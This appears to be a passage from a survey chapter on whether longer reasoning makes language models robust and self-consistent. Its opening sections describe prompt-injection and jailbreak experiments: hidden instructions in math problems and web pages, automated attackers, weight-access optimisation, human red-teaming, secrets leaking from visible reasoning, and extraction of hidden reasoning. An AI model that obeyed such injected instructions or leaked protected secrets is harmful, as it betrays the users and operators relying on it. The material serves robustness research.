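The best-known experiments tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much the models reasoned and how many resources the attacker had. They drew several answers to each prompt and measured the share in which the attack succeeded. They didn't train the models against these attacks.

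Many of the tasks were arithmetic or mathematics problems with an unrelated block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions. Success is easy to judge in these tasks because each has a clear rule and a definite wrong answer.

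On these tasks, more reasoning usually brought the attacker's success rate close to zero. In the mathematics tasks, an attacker with more resources did better at any given amount of reasoning, but with its resources fixed, its success rate approached zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings of the web-page task. When the attacker asked for seven times the correct answer, though, its success rate rose at first, probably because a model that hardly reasons can't carry out the request.

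None of these curves can show that the success rate is exactly zero. If no attack succeeds in 1,000 samples, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 more attempts.

Extra reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An automated attacker that could rewrite its request up to 25 times needed only a few attempts to succeed at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the task, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request. The answer then no longer clearly broke the model's rules, but the automatic grader still counted the attack as a success. More reasoning can't settle what a vague rule forbids. On a fixed set of 35 known attacks, however, the models' safety score rose almost steadily with compute, even though it counted only the worst tenth of the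 responses to each request.

They also tried an attack with full access to the model's weights, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's numerical input directly. Ordinary users don't have this access. The attack succeeded almost every time when there were no limits on the input. More reasoning helped the model resist it in nearly all tasks once the input was limited, but a large enough optimised input still worked well at every level of compute they tested.

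Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of compute without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level and tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Compute level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

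Attacks took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each average is based on 20 successes and has a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value. The three middle levels are therefore indistinguishable, and the gap between the highest and lowest levels is only about twice its standard error. The success rate of prompts from other levels hardly falls after level 3. Human attackers therefore found longer reasoning harder to defeat, but there is no evidence in the table that their success was approaching zero.

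According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can resist an attack only if it can tell instructions from data, clear rules exist, it knows those rules, and it applies them correctly to unfamiliar inputs. Their results concern only the last of these conditions.

Attackers can also try to make the model reason less, which worked far better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Go has no equivalent, since an opponent can't shorten KataGo's search. Most of the other attacks didn't change the amount of reasoning much, so they didn't succeed merely by shortening it.

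These attackers also had far less opportunity to learn than the ones used against KataGo. The automated attacker stopped after 25 attempts, while the original cyclic adversary trained for more than 2,000 GPU-days and was still losing to KataGo with search well into that training. A success rate near zero in a brief attack is therefore weak evidence about a longer one. The robustness gained from inference compute also depends on the attack whose success rate falls most slowly as compute increases, rather than on the average attack.

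### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to set the reasoning length between 100 and 16,000 tokens. In three separate tests, the models had to ignore an irrelevant instruction hidden in their data, keep a secret given in their instructions, and refuse harmful requests.

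Longer reasoning improved most models on the tests with hidden instructions and secrets. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of the hidden instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It kept the secret in around 60% of attacks with short reasoning and 80% with long reasoning. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, with Qwen3-8B staying near 70% at every length. OpenAI found a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the prompts, which told the models explicitly what to ignore or protect, so longer reasoning gave them more chances to notice and apply the rule.

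The results reversed when the measure was forbidden content in the reasoning itself, which an attacker can read in many open models. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model resisted hidden instructions about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%, and the models' resistance to harmful requests typically fell by 20–40%.

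Part of this reversal follows from the measure. Text that already contains a secret still contains it after the model writes more. If each token has a probability of at least $p$ of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, the chance of a leak within $L$ tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It can rise this much even if the model's judgement doesn't get worse.

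The harm from the leak depends on the attack. A secret that appears in visible reasoning is exposed, even if the final answer omits it. An attacker who plants a hidden instruction usually cares only about the final answer, so a model does no harm by mentioning the instruction while deciding to ignore it. Wu and colleagues make this distinction.

Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution. In a public competition, participants made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools while reasoning can also act before they answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in every case at 100 tokens but in only about 87% at 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the result is preliminary. KataGo's search carries no such risk because KataGo doesn't play a move on the board until it has finished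 searching.

The study leaves voting over several samples untested as a defence.

### Inputs far from the training data

OpenAI's approach worked least well on images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a version of o1 misclassified 46% of a set of manipulated images and still misclassified 39% at the highest level of compute shown. They propose that extra compute helps more when the training data better reflects the components of the attacked input, and call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). On this view, a model can't apply a rule to an image it fails to recognise, however long it reasons.

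To separate seeing from reasoning, one experiment had image models describe manipulated pictures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose a label from the description alone. One image model, not trained against such attacks, described a water bird as a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore". Across the image set, more reasoning by Claude didn't help with that model's descriptions. This closely resembles a search whose leaf evaluations all contain the same error.

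To test the hypothesis, McDonald and colleagues compared three related image models with no, light and heavy training on manipulated images. An attacker optimised small changes to a picture until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. To add compute, the researchers repeated an instruction telling the model to trust a written description over the image. The table shows the average number of optimisation steps the attacker needed, with a limit of 100. Attack size is the largest change allowed to a pixel, on a scale of 255.

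| Training on attacks | Size of attack | No instruction | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| None | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Heavy | 16 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |

The heavily trained model gained the most, as the hypothesis predicts. The lightly trained model gained about eight steps against small changes but fewer than three against large ones. This also fits the hypothesis, because small changes leave the image closer to the training data.

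However, most of the gain comes from the first copy of the instruction. For the heavily trained model, that copy added about 25 steps and the next four together added only about 12, with standard errors of eight to ten steps on each average. Repeating a sentence also uses compute very differently from reasoning about the image.

A test of actual reasoning used 200 manipulated images. Asking the models to think before answering raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% without training on attacks, from 56% to 65.5% with light training and from 62% to 73% with heavy training. The gain grew with the amount of training, as the hypothesis predicts, but 200 images are too few to establish that a gain of 9.5 points is larger than one of 6.5. Two much larger models give better support, because their size didn't make up for the lack of training on attacks. Thinking first raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 63.5%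 to 68.5% on the clean images but only from 27% to 27.5% on the manipulated ones. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained 10.5 points on the clean images and 5 on the manipulated ones.

The most relevant test used a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. Thousands of reasoning tokens produced significant gains on manipulated images only after the researchers retrained the part of the model that processes images. But some versions of the retraining gave higher accuracy from the start, and longer reasoning then improved it little. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gains that reasoning could have added.

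The Go results only partly fit the hypothesis. As RICH predicts, a small search nearly stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained on. But defensive training didn't clearly make extra visits more effective against new attacks. Whether this contradicts RICH depends on whether the new attacks count as similar to the training data, since a human player would have recognised most of them as the same trick but the networks didn't.

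Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the outcome. Otherwise, any failure of extra compute could be explained by calling the input unfamiliar. For images, the size of the pixel changes is a rough measure. Go positions and text have no obvious equivalent, so the hypothesis is much harder to test on them.

### Contradictory forecasts

Language models also contradict themselves without adversarial prompting. Fluri and colleagues, who also tested chess engines, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 questions about future events. The models reasoned briefly in text before each forecast. A consistency violation is "strong" if it exceeds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example when a model gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.55 to two wordings of the same question.

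| Check | Relation that should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Four wordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move in the only possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

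These models are now old, but the experiment's control is still useful. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some contradictions could be due to chance. To test this, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words instead of asking four different questions. Strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%, so randomness accounts for less than a fifth of them.

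Each forecast was already the median of three or six samples. More samples could reduce the 6%, but not most of the rest. If the model's typical answer is 0.30 to one wording and 0.55 to another, a thousand samples of each will only make those two estimates more precise. The errors are correlated across samples, like the errors in a game engine that averaging over leaves can't remove.

Averaging over many wordings of a question would make the answers more consistent, much as KataGo averages its policy over rotated copies of the board, though the shared answer could still be wrong. Telling the models to put each question into a standard wording before answering should have had a similar effect, but it brought no clear improvement.

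With another prompt, the models also had to consider the opposite question. GPT-4's negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrasing failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes' rule failures from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to about five questions and could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that reducing negation failures also reduced the other kinds.

In a separate test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail at first but no longer denied it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. This 5% inconsistency rate is far lower than in forecasting, probably because a criminal record can be summarized in a few simple facts.

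*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) extended these checks to logical relations such as consequence, which means that if one event implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second. Contradictory forecasts can also cost money, through a set of bets that economists call a Dutch book. A forecaster who gives both an event and its opposite a probability of 60% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. Anyone who sells both bets collects $1.20, pays out $1 whatever happens and keeps 20 cents.

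In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the largest such guaranteed profit to measure incoherence in forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could raise it tenfold. Those details, like Lan and colleagues' extra stones in Go, should not have changed the answer.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, report that the best forecasting systems now compete with human experts but still give forecasts that break the laws of probability. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set can make them less accurate. The researchers improved both consistency and accuracy by training another model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which is information that a correction of the final numbers lacks.

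### Noise and persistent contradictions

The more recent *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates contradictions that averaging can remove from those it can't. Potash tested whether the probabilities that seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, give for the parts of a problem agree with their probability for the whole. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful, and gives a claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. Its overall probability for the claim should then be $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$. If it answers 0.65 when asked directly, its probabilities contradict each other.

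Potash asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated some of them in three wordings. If $\mu$ is the typical size of the contradiction that persists across wordings and $\sigma$ is the noise from one wording to the next, the typical gap after averaging over $k$ wordings is

$$\sqrt{\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

With a single wording, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 look about equally inconsistent, with gaps of 0.57 and 0.54 in log-odds. Averaging over unlimited wordings would remove the part of the gap that varies with wording ($\sigma$ = 0.50 for Gemini and 0.53 for GLM) and leave the persistent part ($\mu$ = 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM). The difference in $\mu$ is uncertain, since the 95% intervals run from 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini and from 0 to 0.25 for GLM.

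Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had substantial persistent contradictions. DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions but consistently wrong on a few, so it would do well on a test that counts only typical errors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with an average gap of less than two percentage points.

Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. Within each model, the wordings that led to more reasoning didn't lead to smaller contradictions either. But each model ran at only one effort setting, and models may reason longer on confusing questions, so the comparison doesn't show how raising the effort on the same question would affect coherence.

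In all seven models, larger gaps between contradictory answers were associated with larger errors against the known correct probabilities, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can still use the gap to decide which answers to distrust.

### Consistency at different effort settings

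The closest equivalent to the chess node sweep is in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 a shuffled list of statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. They paired each list with an equivalent version that rewords some statements in reverse, such as "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles everything again. They ran 200 pairs at each of nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 names, and a separate set with 2,048 names.

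| Effort | Up to 1,024 names: same answer | 2,048 names: same answer | 2,048 names: original right | 2,048 names: equivalent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 96.0% | 82.5% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.4% | 67.0% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

In one of the language-model results most favourable to extra compute, more reasoning effort cut contradictions from 20.8% of pairs to 0.6% with up to 1,024 names. Going from low to high effort roughly doubled the number of reasoning tokens and cut contradictions almost sevenfold. At high effort, accuracy was 99.9% on the original versions and 99.4% on the equivalent ones, so errors nearly disappeared too.

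With 2,048 names, the model contradicted itself on a third of the pairs even at high effort. Nothing cut its reasoning short, and it used more than 15,000 tokens per answer on average. The longer lists can't be the whole explanation, because this set also presented the statements differently. The contrast still shows that a near-perfect score on one range of problems is weak evidence of how the model will do on problems just outside it.

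The same set shows that answers can be consistent without being accurate. The model agreed with itself most often at low effort, on 82.5% of pairs. The published accuracies imply that at low effort both answers were right on about 50% of pairs and both wrong on about 32%, while at high effort both were right on about 63% and both wrong on about 4%. More reasoning improved the answers but made them less consistent, so a test that measured only consistency would have ranked low effort first.

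Longer reasoning can also fail to produce an answer. Qwen3.5-27B was nearly perfect when it finished within the 24,000-token limit, but it often didn't finish. Counting those cases as wrong lowers its accuracy to 87.0% on the original versions and 79.1% on the equivalent ones. An engine, by contrast, can always return the best move it has found so far when its search budget runs out.

Jiang and Zhai also tried to remove the weakness from the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by training it. Training on correct answers for other relations, such as size comparisons, led to perfect scores on those relations but no clear gain on "front" and "behind". Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and matching answers raised agreement on the untrained words from 57.3% to 73.3%, but the model still failed on the longest lists. As in Go, how widely a repair generalized depended on the training, and no repair fixed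 the whole class of errors.

Raising a model's effort setting doesn't always make it reason more. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 choose between options by answering with a single letter, and tested whether its choices depended on an option's position instead of its content. Raising the effort setting didn't reduce this position bias, but the model reasoned on none of the prompts at the two lowest settings and on only about a fifth at the highest. The test therefore measures the effect of the setting more than the effect of reasoning, and a fair comparison has to record how many tokens the model used.

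### When longer reasoning does worse

Deeper search can make a game engine play worse in certain positions, and longer reasoning can similarly make a language model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. The paper builds on earlier findings that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones because they are better at following misleading signals or copying unwanted patterns. Like the artificial games with lookahead pathology, these tasks were designed to produce the effect, so they show that it exists but not that it is common.

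Longer reasoning has mixed effects on ordinary tasks. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, to test how accurately models grade answers. More reasoning helped on average, but most models levelled off. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.701 without reasoning to 0.760 at low effort and then hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 throughout. The small GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 0.750 to 0.700 at low effort and recovered only to 0.742 at high effort.

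Average scores can hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) ran eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents. Every model failed some tasks at its highest effort setting that it had solved at its lowest.

Because each model ran only once per setting, many of these losses could be chance. A model that solves a task 80% of the time at both settings will appear to lose it in 16% of comparisons. Leela's 19 endgame positions are clearer evidence of real losses because search replaced the right move with a wrong one at all three search budgets. Running each Terminal-Bench task 20 times per setting would show which losses are real.
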